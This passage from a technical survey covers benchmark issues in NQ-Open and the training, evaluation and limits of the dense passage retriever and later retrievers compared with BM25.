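| System | Wikipedia searched | Exact match, unchanged answers | Exact match, changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
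| DPR | February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| DPR with further training on newer data | February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| BART, closed-book | none | 28.8% | 5.3% |

With the newer Wikipedia, DPR's score on questions whose answers had changed rose by only 4.3 points. Retrieval improved much more, as the share of these questions with the correct answer string in the top 50 passages rose from 35.4% to 60.3%. Some of those strings may appear by coincidence, but the reader clearly failed to use many of the updated passages. Further training helped, but the system still did much worse on these questions than on those whose answers had not changed. Updating the corpus is therefore not enough to keep a system up to date if its training questions are old.

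Questions that depend on place are rarer in NQ-Open, because annotators often rejected them as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi created more by deleting place names from existing questions. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?", for example, is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. With no place specified, DPR correctly answered 23.8% of the questions meant to be about the United States, but only 2.9% of those about rarely mentioned places. The figure for the United States comes from just 42 questions, but the pattern suggests that systems trained on NQ-Open tend to answer as if the user were American.

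### Wrong and outdated reference answers

Other reference answers were wrong from the start. For "Who was inducted into the national inventors hall of fame first?", NQ-Open lists John Fitch, who entered in 2006, but Thomas Edison entered in 1973. The annotator may have confused the order of induction with the order of birth, since Fitch is the earliest-born inventor on the list.

Min and colleagues found this error when they compared their answers with the originals. For 29.4% of the development questions, their list did not include the NQ-Open answer. They examined 50 of these disagreements. In 22, the answers differed only in wording, such as "Gerald Scarfe" and "Gerald Anthony Scarfe", in seven the answer depended on the date, and in 13 the NQ-Open answer was wrong. If those 50 are typical, about 8% of development questions have a wrong reference answer. The rate may differ for the test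 set, where five people annotated each question.

Later audits differ in what they count as a fault. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, removed test questions whose answers change over time or whose reference answers had serious errors. This left 3,020 of the 3,610 questions, a loss of 16%, and some factual errors remained.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how many answers had become outdated since the data set's release. They used the 7,830 questions in the original development set, the source of the NQ-Open test set. A language model classified 10.19% of these questions as depending on the date. An automated web search in July 2025 then found a current answer that differed from the data set's for 24.19% of those, or about 2.5% of the whole set.

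The estimate is rough. Human reviewers accepted 89.52% of the 105 search results checked across the study's five data sets, so some of the apparent changes are probably search errors. Still, the combined evidence suggests that far more questions could become outdated than already have. Mistakes by the original annotators may be a bigger problem than the age of the answers.

### Why researchers keep the old version

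Researchers have a good reason not to correct all this as they go, because changes would make their scores harder to compare. *SF-QA* (2021), which introduced a library for evaluating open-domain systems, tested a leading system on copies of Wikipedia from different years and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the copy. If one team searches a 2018 copy and another a 2021 copy, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the systems. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) warns that such differences can make comparisons unfair, and says its processed articles will be released so that others can use the same text. *You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) used the December 2018 corpus and 100-word passages of earlier work "for a fair comparison".

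When the corpus and reference answers are fixed, two similar systems will usually lose the same point to a wrong reference answer. Both scores may be too low, but the difference between them is still some evidence of which system is better. This works well for comparing DPR with BM25, since both search the same passages and pass what they find to a reader.

The argument is weaker when the systems have different sources of knowledge. A reader that relies on the 2018 corpus tends to give answers from around the time of the annotations. A language model trained on newer text, or one that searches the live web, may give the current answer and be marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this happened on 9.5% to 24.1% of the date-dependent questions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% to 2.5% of all questions. The highest figure, for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, is doubtful because the same model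 helped extract the "current" answers from the search results.

Some recent studies avoid the problem by filtering the questions first. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how context and wording affect which facts language models can produce, draws on NQ-Open and three other question sets but removes questions that are ambiguous, have several answers or have answers that are likely to change. Filtering gives cleaner reference answers, but the scores are no longer comparable with those on the full 3,610 questions.

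## How the dense passage retriever works and is trained

DPR and BM25 search the same 21 million Wikipedia passages, so their results differ only because they rank the passages differently. BM25 ranks them with a fixed formula based on word counts, while DPR uses two neural networks that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on 58,880 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with a passage that answers it.

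### Two encoders and a dot product

Both of DPR's encoders start as copies of BERT-base, a version of Google's BERT language model with about 110 million parameters. BERT turns each token of a text into a vector of 768 numbers, and does the same for a marker at the start of the text. DPR keeps only the marker's vector and uses it to represent the whole text. During training, one copy adapts to questions and the other to passages, so their weights drift apart. The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of the two vectors:

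sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the question encoder and E_P is the passage encoder. Karpukhin and colleagues call this similarity decomposable because each vector can be computed without the other. Their passage encoder therefore had to process all of Wikipedia only once, which took about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs. A network of the same size that read the question and passage together would need at least that long for every question, or more than three and a half years for the NQ-Open test set.

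The drawback is that the encoder summarises each passage independently of the question. A passage about the Irish Sea gets the same 768 numbers whether the question is how many passengers cross it each year or where it meets the Atlantic.

Other similarity measures are also decomposable. Karpukhin and colleagues tried Euclidean distance, which did about as well as the dot product, and cosine similarity, which did worse. They kept the dot product because it is simpler.

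### Searching 21 million vectors

Comparing a question with every passage would take about 16 billion multiplications (21 million passages times 768 numbers per vector). DPR avoids most of them with FAISS, an open-source library for vector search. Karpukhin and colleagues used a FAISS index that links each vector to its near neighbours in a graph. The search starts at one point in the graph and keeps moving to neighbours closer to the question. It examines only a small part of the collection, so it can miss a good passage.

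| Step | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the passages | 8.8 hours on 8 GPUs | not needed |
| Building the index | 8.5 hours on one server | about 30 minutes |
| Search speed | 995 questions per second | 23.7 questions per second per processor thread |

The conditions of the search speed comparison favoured DPR. Its index was in the memory of a server with 512 GB, while BM25 read its index from files, and the BM25 figure is for a single thread. DPR needs far more storage than BM25. At four bytes per number, its vectors alone take up about 65 GB, and *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) puts the size of such indexes at nearly 100 GB.

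Any change to the passage encoder makes all the stored vectors outdated. This is a minor problem for a finished system but a serious one for anyone searching the collection during training.

### What the training loss measures

DPR learns by contrast. For each question, training compares the score of the right passage with the scores of several wrong ones, known as negatives. It first converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using the exponential function:

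P(right passage) = e^sim(q, right) / (e^sim(q, right) + sum over wrong passages of e^sim(q, wrong))

loss = −log P(right passage)

The loss uses the natural logarithm. It is close to zero when the right passage's share is close to 1, and it grows as the wrong passages take a larger share. Training adjusts both encoders in small steps to reduce the loss.

Suppose the right passage for the question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings* scores 5, and two passages that belong to other questions, on zip codes and hair colour, score 2 and 1. The right passage's share of the exponentiated scores is 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 0.94. The loss is only 0.07, so this comparison changes the encoders very little.

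If we add a passage that is about the film trilogy but doesn't include the villain's name, it might score 4. A wrong passage that looks right, like this one, is called a hard negative.

| Passage | Score | e^score | Share without the hard negative | Share with the hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage | 5 | 148.4 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Hard negative | 4 | 54.6 | – | 0.26 |
| Zip codes | 2 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
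| Hair colour | 1 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The loss rises from 0.07 to 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong passage's score equals that passage's share, so training pushes down harder on wrong passages with larger shares. The hard negative receives about 84% of the downward push, and the other two wrong passages split the rest. To reduce the loss, the encoders have to learn to distinguish a passage that names the villain from one that only discusses the films.

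### Where the wrong passages come from

A training set lists right passages but rarely wrong ones, so Karpukhin and colleagues had to choose the wrong passages, called negatives, themselves. Most negatives need almost no extra computation because DPR reuses passages already in the training batch. Each batch has 128 questions, each with its right passage, and DPR treats the other 127 questions' right passages as wrong for that question. Encoding 128 questions and 128 passages gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores. If each question had its own 127 negatives, DPR would have to encode 16,384 passages for the same number of scores.

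These in-batch negatives are nearly always about a different subject, like the passage on zip codes. To get harder negatives, Karpukhin and colleagues ran each question through BM25 and took a high-ranking passage that did not contain the answer. Each question is also compared with all 128 of these passages, so it has 255 negatives in total.

They compared several ways of choosing negatives by their top-k retrieval accuracy on the development set, with k at 5, 20 and 100.

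| Wrong passages for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6% | 63.1% | 78.3% |
| 7 random passages | 47.0% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0% | 63.3% | 74.8% |
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the same batch | 51.1% | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 127 from the same batch | 55.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
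| 31 from the same batch and 32 BM25 passages | 65.0% | 77.3% | 84.4% |
| 127 from the same batch and 128 BM25 passages | 65.8% | 78.0% | 84.9% |

Taking each question's seven negative passages from the same batch raised top-5 accuracy from 42.6% to 51.1%. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that this is because reusing passages creates more training pairs. That can't be the whole explanation, since each question has seven negatives in both cases.

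Training DPR with 63 negatives per question, about half of them from BM25, gave top-5 accuracy 9.2 points higher than training with 127 easy negatives, so the difficulty of the negatives matters more than their number. Adding one BM25 passage per question to the batch of 128 raised top-5 accuracy by 10 points but top-100 accuracy by only 1.8. These harder negatives seem mainly to teach DPR to rank a right passage above similar wrong ones. Adding a second BM25 passage per question did not help further.

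DPR needs little training data. Trained on only 1,000 question-passage pairs, it retrieved better than BM25 on the development set, and it kept improving up to the full 59,000. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that a good dense retriever needed either very many labelled pairs or special pretraining. BERT's general pretraining evidently supplies much of what the encoders need.

DPR can also be trained without annotated passages. When Karpukhin and colleagues replaced each annotated passage with the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, top-20 accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%. The same method lets them train DPR on data sets that supply only questions and answers.

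### What top-k accuracy counts

When each system retrieves 100 passages per question, DPR finds one containing the answer for 85.4% of NQ-Open test questions and BM25 for 73.7%. DPR's lead is 11.7 points, down from 19.3 points with 20 passages. BM25 often finds a passage with the answer but ranks it lower.

Retrieval researchers traditionally report recall, the share of all relevant texts that a system finds, which is a stricter measure than top-k accuracy. If ten passages support an answer and only one is in the top 20, the question counts fully towards top-20 accuracy, but recall is 10%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) note in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that some papers call top-k accuracy "recall@k". Full credit for one passage is reasonable in question answering, since a reader may need only one to find the answer.

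A bigger problem is that a passage can contain the answer string without supporting the answer, like the one about Alabama's food tax. One question in the training data asks who developed the first periodic table with eight columns, and the reference answer is Dmitri Mendeleev. Only one of the top three passages that DPR retrieved contains that name. It mentions in passing that Mendeleev's work had been published, then describes how the English chemist John Newlands sorted the elements into eight groups. The passage counts as a success because it contains Mendeleev's name, even though it would more likely lead a reader to answer "Newlands".

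*Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) checked 20 training questions for which one of DPR's top three passages contained the answer string. In 30% of these cases, the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer. With only 20 questions, the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The effect on top-20 accuracy is probably smaller, because another of the 20 passages may support the answer.

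The string test can also be too strict. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people label whether retrieved text held enough information to answer each of 115 questions from Natural Questions and three other data sets. Checking for the answer string matched the human label 81% of the time. The string was missing from 24% of the sufficient texts, which can happen when two people share a name and the text supports a different answer. The test also passed some insufficient texts, which made up 13% of those containing the string. Joren and colleagues chose difficult examples, so these error rates may be higher than those on NQ-Open.

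### A replication with a stronger baseline

The size of DPR's lead over BM25 also depends on how well BM25 was set up. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, used the trained encoders that Karpukhin's team had released and rewrote the rest of the system from scratch. They tested the DPR version trained on several data sets together, which does slightly better on NQ-Open than the version trained on Natural Questions alone.

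| Retriever | Top 20, original | Top 20, replication | Top 100, original | Top 100, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR (several data sets) | 79.4% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| BM25 | 59.1% | 62.9% | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| DPR and BM25 combined | 78.0% | 82.7% | 83.9% | 88.1% |

When Ma and colleagues replicated the experiments, their DPR results were almost identical to the original paper's, but BM25 did better. This reduced DPR's lead in top-20 accuracy from 20.3 points to 16.6. They could not find the cause because the original team had not released its BM25 code. The finding that 1,000 training pairs are enough to beat BM25 also relies on the original team's baseline, so that margin may be smaller than it looked.

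The replication reversed one conclusion. Karpukhin and colleagues had found that adding BM25's score to DPR's made retrieval on NQ-Open slightly worse. Ma and colleagues found that it helped, by 3.2 points on top-20 accuracy. Their combined score is:

combined score = sim(q, p) + α × BM25(q, p)

They set the weight α to 0.55 after trying a range of values on the development set.

Combining DPR and BM25 works because they find different passages. On average, their top-20 lists had only about two passages in common, or 6.1% of all the passages in either list. Two examples from the original paper show why. For "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", DPR retrieved a passage about the Irish Sea, while BM25 returned one about British Cycling that repeats "England" and "Ireland". For "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?", BM25 found the rare name and the actor, Paul Kaye,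 while DPR returned a passage about an unrelated Norwegian actor.

Better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. With the original reader and scoring method, the combined retriever and DPR alone both reached an exact match of 41.2%. The replication reused the released encoders, so it confirms how well they retrieve but does not test whether repeating the training would produce equally good encoders.

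### Learning to retrieve before DPR

DPR's predecessors also used two encoders and a dot product, but learned from different signals. Lee and colleagues first trained ORQA, their 2019 system, to match a sentence to the text around it. They removed the sentence from that text in 90% of the examples, so the encoders could not rely on finding the same words. They left it in for the other 10%, because shared words are still a useful clue.

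ORQA then trained its question encoder and reader together, using only questions and answer strings. It retrieved a few blocks of text, looked for the answer string in them, and raised the scores of the blocks and spans that contained the string. This can reward a coincidental match, and Lee and colleagues relied on pretraining to steer the retriever towards text that supports the answer. They kept the passage encoder fixed during this stage to avoid encoding 13 million blocks again. Karpukhin and colleagues saw that as a weakness because the passage vectors never adapted to real questions.

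Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, made retrieval part of language-model pretraining. Their system hides a name or date in a sentence, retrieves passages, and tries to predict the missing words. A passage z then has its score adjusted in proportion to:

(P(missing words given z) / P(missing words) − 1) × P(z)

P(z) is the probability the retriever assigns to the passage, and P(missing words) is the probability of the missing words averaged over all the retrieved passages, weighted by P(z). Training raises a passage's score if it makes the correct words more likely than average and lowers it if it makes them less likely. One test sentence was about constructing a triangle "because 3 is a ___ prime", with "Fermat" missing. REALM gave the right word a probability of 0.129 on average across its passages, but almost 1 with a passage that describes 257 as a Fermat prime. The expression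 in brackets is then about 6.8, which strongly raises that passage's score without anyone having to label it as relevant.

REALM updates its passage encoder during pretraining, so its index keeps going out of date. Guu and colleagues used a second process to re-encode the whole collection about every 500 training steps. They measured retrieval before any training on questions, and when they refreshed the index 30 times less often, the share of development questions with an answer in the top five passages fell from 38.5% to 15.1%. The full pretraining ran for 200,000 steps on 64 Google TPU chips, with another 16 encoding passages.

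DPR uses a much simpler approach, with no extra pretraining, and reached an exact match of 41.5% on NQ-Open, compared with 40.4% for REALM. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried training the retriever and reader together, as ORQA does, and got the same score on the development set as training them separately. Labelled pairs of questions and passages were apparently a good enough substitute for the more elaborate methods, at least on a data set with tens of thousands of pairs.

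### Better negatives after DPR

Several later retrievers kept DPR's loss but changed the passages it compares. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, argue that in-batch negatives are too easy to teach a retriever much. Suppose 100 of the 21 million passages could plausibly be mistaken for the right one. If the other 127 passages in a batch were drawn at random from Wikipedia, only about one batch in 1,650 would contain any of those 100. The remaining negatives, like the passage on hair colour, would contribute very little to the loss and would barely change the encoders.

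BM25 negatives are harder, but they are passages that a keyword matcher wrongly ranks highly, and a dense retriever makes different mistakes. ANCE, a method from Xiong and colleagues, therefore searches the whole collection with the retriever being trained and uses the wrong passages it ranks highly as negatives. As in REALM, a second process refreshes the index while training continues. Starting from DPR's released encoders, ANCE raised top-20 accuracy on NQ-Open from 78.4% to 81.9%.

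Some hard negatives may actually be correct, because annotators normally mark only one or a few passages per question and never see most of the others. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) examined highly ranked but unlabelled passages for 100 questions from MS MARCO, the collection of Bing queries, and found that about 70% were relevant. If the passage that scored 4 in the worked example did name the villain, training would lower the score of a correct passage.

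RocketQA filters out such passages with a cross-encoder, a network that reads a question and passage together. A cross-encoder is too slow to search all of Wikipedia but practical for checking a few candidates per question. Qu and colleagues tested the filter on MS MARCO using mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first relevant passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second place, and so on. On a scale of 0 to 100, the retriever scored 33.3 with in-batch negatives shared across several GPUs. Adding unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score to 26.0, while adding filtered ones raised it to 36.4. For Natural Questions, Karpukhin's team could use a simpler filter, rejecting any BM25 passage that contained the short answer.

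Qu and colleagues also used the cross-encoder to label passages for new questions, which gave the retriever more training data and raised the score to 37.0. On NQ-Open, the complete method reached a top-20 accuracy of 82.7%. Some of its lead over DPR may come from initializing its encoders with ERNIE 2.0, a Baidu language model, instead of BERT. With DPR's reader, the exact match score for answers rose only from 41.5% to 42.0%.

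### Training without questions

Contriever, the retriever of Izacard and colleagues, learns without labelled questions. It treats two random spans of text from the same document as a matching pair. The spans may overlap, which encourages the encoder to use shared words, as BM25 does. For negatives, Contriever keeps a long queue of vectors from earlier batches, so it can compare each text with many others without encoding them again. A second copy of the encoder, which changes more slowly, produces these vectors so that old and new ones remain comparable.

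| Retriever | What is different about its training | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (Ma and colleagues) | no training | 62.9% | 78.3% |
| Contriever | no labelled questions | 67.8% | 82.1% |
| DPR | negatives from the batch and BM25 | 78.4% | 85.4% |
| ANCE | negatives from its own search results | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| RocketQA | filtered negatives and extra questions | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| DPR and BM25 combined (Ma and colleagues) | DPR trained on several data sets | 82.7% | 88.1% |

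Contriever beats BM25 on NQ-Open without training on any questions, and its top-100 accuracy is within 3.3 points of DPR's. Earlier pretraining methods had not beaten BM25 without training questions. Izacard and colleagues report a top-20 accuracy of 50.9% for pretraining on ORQA's sentence-matching task alone, and 59.8% for pretraining to predict hidden names and dates, as REALM does. Training on labelled questions still adds about 10 points of accuracy at the top of the ranking.

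In the last row, adding BM25's scores to DPR's gives about the same accuracy as RocketQA, with no new training of the encoders. The comparison is not exact, because the combined system uses the slightly stronger DPR trained on several data sets. Still, a researcher who compared a new retriever only with DPR, or with the original BM25 figure, could easily overestimate how much the new training method improved accuracy.

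### Retrievers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still studying DPR and Contriever in 2025. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), which examines what training adds to a retriever's knowledge, includes both, along with RepLlama. RepLlama also compares vectors, but its encoder is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as BERT-base.

Other work follows REALM in treating retrieval as part of the language model. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) traces this approach through RETRO and Atlas, two systems from 2022. RETRO showed that a model with a large external collection of text can match models with more parameters. Atlas performed well with only a few training examples, and Atlas's collection can be updated without changing the part that writes the answers. Such systems retrieve some of the facts that a language model would otherwise have to store in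 its weights.

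## What dense retrievers learn and where they fail

DPR beats BM25 on NQ-Open but not on every set of questions about Wikipedia. Karpukhin and colleagues tested both on five data sets, and BM25 won on one of them, SQuAD. This suggests that DPR's lead on NQ-Open doesn't come from a general ability to find evidence. The table gives top-20 accuracy.

| Data set | Source of the questions | BM25 | DPR trained on that data set | DPR trained on all except SQuAD |
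|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Google queries | 59.1% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA | trivia websites | 66.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| WebQuestions | Google's search suggestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| CuratedTREC | TREC and web sources | 70.9% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| SQuAD | annotators looking at a paragraph | 68.8% | 63.2% | 51.6% |

Karpukhin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the SQuAD result: the questions share words with the paragraphs, which favours BM25, and they come from only a little over 500 Wikipedia articles, which gives DPR a very skewed training sample. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the result, since DPR had 70,096 SQuAD questions to learn from and only 58,880 from Natural Questions.

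The original experiments don't separate these explanations. However, the version of DPR in the last column never trained on SQuAD's skewed sample, yet it did even worse. The shared words are therefore probably the bigger factor, although this version also hadn't trained on questions written in SQuAD's style.

### Simple questions about rare entities

Losing on SQuAD might not matter much in practice, because its questions are artificial. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found a more worrying failure on questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". They built a test set called EntityQuestions from 24 kinds of fact in Wikidata, a public database, using a fixed template to turn up to 1,000 facts of each kind into questions. They used only facts that a sentence in Wikipedia also states.

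| Questions (top-20 accuracy) | BM25 | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 80.1% | 79.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 72.0% | 49.7% | 56.7% |
| What is the capital of …? | 90.6% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Who was … created by? | 72.6% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Who is … married to? | 89.7% | 35.6% | 48.1% |
| Where was … born? | 75.3% | 25.4% | 41.8% |
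| Who is …'s child? | 85.0% | 19.2% | 33.8% |

The templates suit BM25 because each question consists of a name and a few common words. But the questions are ordinary ones, and a retriever that fails on three quarters of those about birthplaces has an obvious weakness.

Sciavolino and colleagues then measured how well known each entity was by the number of Wikipedia links to it. DPR did well on the best-known entities and much worse on lesser-known ones, while BM25's performance depended less on how well known the entity was. DPR also did better on entities that had appeared in its training questions.

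Rare names are only part of the problem. For three kinds of question, Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR further on up to 8,000 facts that shared no words with the test facts.

| Further training (top-20 accuracy) | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Same question wording as the test | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 74.7% | 79.9% | 76.2% |
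| Same wording, passage encoder only | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Same wording, question encoder only | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| BM25, for comparison | 75.3% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

After extra training on birthplace questions, DPR could find the birthplaces of people who weren't in its training data. It seems to fail mainly when a rare name appears in an unfamiliar kind of question. For birthplaces, most of the improvement came from updating the passage encoder. A plot of the passage vectors suggests why. Before the extra training, passages that answer birthplace questions were close together, so the dot product barely distinguished them. Afterwards they were more spread out.

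Extra training on birthplace questions reduced DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8% and raised its EntityQuestions average only to 56.2%. When Sciavolino and colleagues mixed Natural Questions back into the training, DPR's Natural Questions accuracy fell only to 70.8%, but its EntityQuestions average dropped to 47.4%, below its level before the extra training.

A passage encoder trained on PAQ, a large set of automatically generated questions, gave better results. With its passage vectors fixed and a separate question encoder trained for each kind of question, this setup reached 68.4%. That is still short of BM25, and a real system would need a way to pick the right question encoder for each question.

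Another remedy is to choose documents by the entities a question names rather than by similarity. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) do this in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* and report more accurate answers to such questions than with either dense or keyword retrieval.

### Transfer to other collections

BEIR, a benchmark that Thakur and colleagues released in 2021, tests retrievers on many kinds of tasks they were not trained on. Its collections range from 3,600 documents to several million. Sciavolino and colleagues report that dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on most of its data sets. Together with the EntityQuestions results, this suggests that DPR's advantage on NQ-Open depends heavily on training on similar questions.

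Researchers responded with retrievers meant to transfer better, including Contriever, but the newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar queries. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger encoder with 2,560-dimensional vectors. One of their benchmarks was BRIGHT, whose complex questions often share few words with the documents that help answer them. They trained the model on 70% of the questions in each BRIGHT category and tested it on the rest. It found 98.2% of the relevant documents for the training questions but only 24.5% for the new ones.

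That is a harsh measure, because a model may return only as many documents as are relevant. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly reflects their training set-up. Still, the new questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so this test should have been easier than the transfer BEIR was designed to test.

Dense retrievers can also do worse on larger collections. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) added a million MS MARCO passages to SciFact, a much smaller collection. The share of relevant documents that a dense retriever placed in its top ten fell by roughly 20%, even though the added passages were mostly irrelevant. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) still finds blind spots for particular entities in off-the-shelf retrievers, though lightweight classifiers can predict them.

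### Does training add knowledge?

One possible reason for DPR's trouble with rare entities is that BERT, the model it starts from, contains little information about them. Reichman and Heck (2024) argue more generally in *Dense Passage Retrieval: Is it Retrieving?* that DPR's training adds no facts to BERT and only makes the facts already there easier to reach. If so, the facts in BERT limit what the retriever can find.

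Reichman and Heck's first experiment used linear probing, which involves freezing a network, taking the vectors from one of its layers, and training a simple classifier on them to do some task. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain information that helps with the task. Reichman and Heck gave their probe the vectors of a question, one correct passage and one to four hard negatives, and trained it to pick the correct passage.

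DPR's training apparently did not make the right passage any easier to recognise. With two passages, the probe was right 84% of the time using the last layer of ordinary BERT and 82% using DPR's. With five passages, it was right 61% of the time using BERT's last layer and 56% using DPR's, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of that five-passage gap disappears when the probe uses each model's best layer, because DPR's best layer reached 60%.

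The second experiment measured how much each neuron contributes to the network's output. Neuron attribution scales a neuron's weight w from zero up to its trained value and adds up the effect on the output P along the way:

attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

If the output is 0.2 with the weight at zero and 0.7 with the weight at its trained value, the attribution is 0.5. Reichman and Heck counted a neuron as active if its attribution was more than a tenth of the highest attribution.

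Each of BERT's 12 blocks contains an intermediate layer and an output layer, which some researchers compare to the keys and values of a memory. DPR's training increased the number of active neurons in the intermediate layers but not in the output layers. For "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", the number of strongly active neurons rose from 100 to 533. Ordinary BERT's top five passages for this question included articles on *The Sword of Shannara* and *The Enchanted Apples of Oz*, while DPR's were about Saruman (twice), Sauron, Morgoth and Legolas. Reichman and Heck suggest that training creates more routes to the same stored knowledge, so that differently worded texts can reach it.

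In the third experiment, they tried to remove facts from BERT before training it as a retriever. They chose 284 questions that both DPR and the probe had matched to the right passage, had GPT-4 write a false statement for each, and used three editing methods to overwrite the true fact. They treated a fact as removed if the probe could no longer pick the right passage. Depending on the editing method, between 81% and 100% of the removed facts were still missing after DPR training.

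### The 2025 reproduction

In *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, Yao, Wang and Zuccon repeated Reichman and Heck's first two experiments and extended them to MS MARCO and other retrievers. They had to guess at parts of the method because Reichman and Heck had not released code or said where their hard negatives came from.

| Retriever | Effect of retrieval training on the probe's accuracy | Effect on active neurons in the intermediate layers |
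|---|---|---|
| DPR, question encoder | little change | more |
| DPR, passage encoder | often lower | more |
| Contriever | little change | fewer |
| RepLlama | 18–22% higher in the deeper layers | fewer |

For DPR, the overall trend held on both data sets, although accuracy was 10–15 points lower than Reichman and Heck had reported. But the neuron pattern reversed for Contriever, which averages a text's token vectors, and for RepLlama, which uses the last token's vector. RepLlama's probe also improved with training. So the finding that retrieval training spreads knowledge over more neurons applies to DPR, but not to dense retrievers in general.

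Yao, Wang and Zuccon did not repeat the fact-removal experiment in their reproduction. They also warn that neuron attribution may be unreliable for retrievers. The method requires an output to measure, and Reichman and Heck did not clearly say which one they used. For a language model, the obvious output is the probability of the next word, but an encoder produces only a vector. Yao, Wang and Zuccon measured changes in that vector.

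### What probing cannot show

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the retriever uses it. DPR ranks passages by a dot product, while a probe can give any weight to each number in the vectors. Choosing among five passages is also far easier than searching 21 million.

There is a more basic problem with the probe in the reproduction. It joins the question vector q and the passage vectors p₁ to p_N into one long list, and gives each position i in the list of passages a score:

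score of position i = aᵢ · q + bᵢ₁ · p₁ + … + bᵢN · p_N + cᵢ

The letters a, b and c are the weights the probe learns. The question and the passages contribute separately, with no term that multiplies one by the other. The question can therefore make the probe favour a position, but not a passage based on its content. When the right passage is equally likely to be in any position, the question doesn't help.

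Such a probe can beat guessing only by learning how right passages differ from hard negatives in general. For example, right passages may tend to come from the start of an article because annotators favor them. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT knows which passage answers which question. Reichman and Heck did not describe the structure of their probe, but if it had the same form, this problem affects their first experiment and their third, which used the probe to decide whether a fact was gone.

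EntityQuestions also counts against a strict version of the claim. Extra training raised DPR's accuracy on birthplaces from 25.4% to 73.9% for people who did not appear in that training. BERT might already have stored all those birthplaces, but it seems more likely that DPR learned to match a name to the passage about that person. BM25 stores no facts and reaches 75.3%. A retriever needs some way to represent a name, but it doesn't need to store the answer.

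Knowing the answer may still help, and a different type of retriever provides some evidence for this. SEAL, a generative retriever, finds passages by writing short strings that occur in them. In *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval*, Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko (2026) found that SEAL ranked a correct passage first for 75.0% of the Natural Questions queries where its strings included the answer, compared with 34.9% of those where they did not. Some of that difference could reflect easier questions. When asked where the Southern Song had their capital, SEAL returned passages about country music and the American South instead of 12th-century China.

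### How many sets of passages a vector can pick out

Dense retrievers also face a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how many dimensions (numbers per vector) a retriever needs if a query might call for any possible set of k documents out of n. In the current version of their argument, all vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy:

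d ≥ log(number of possible sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof bounds how many query vectors fit in a limited space. Two queries that call for different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders. Because each ranking needs a gap of 2γ, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them fit.

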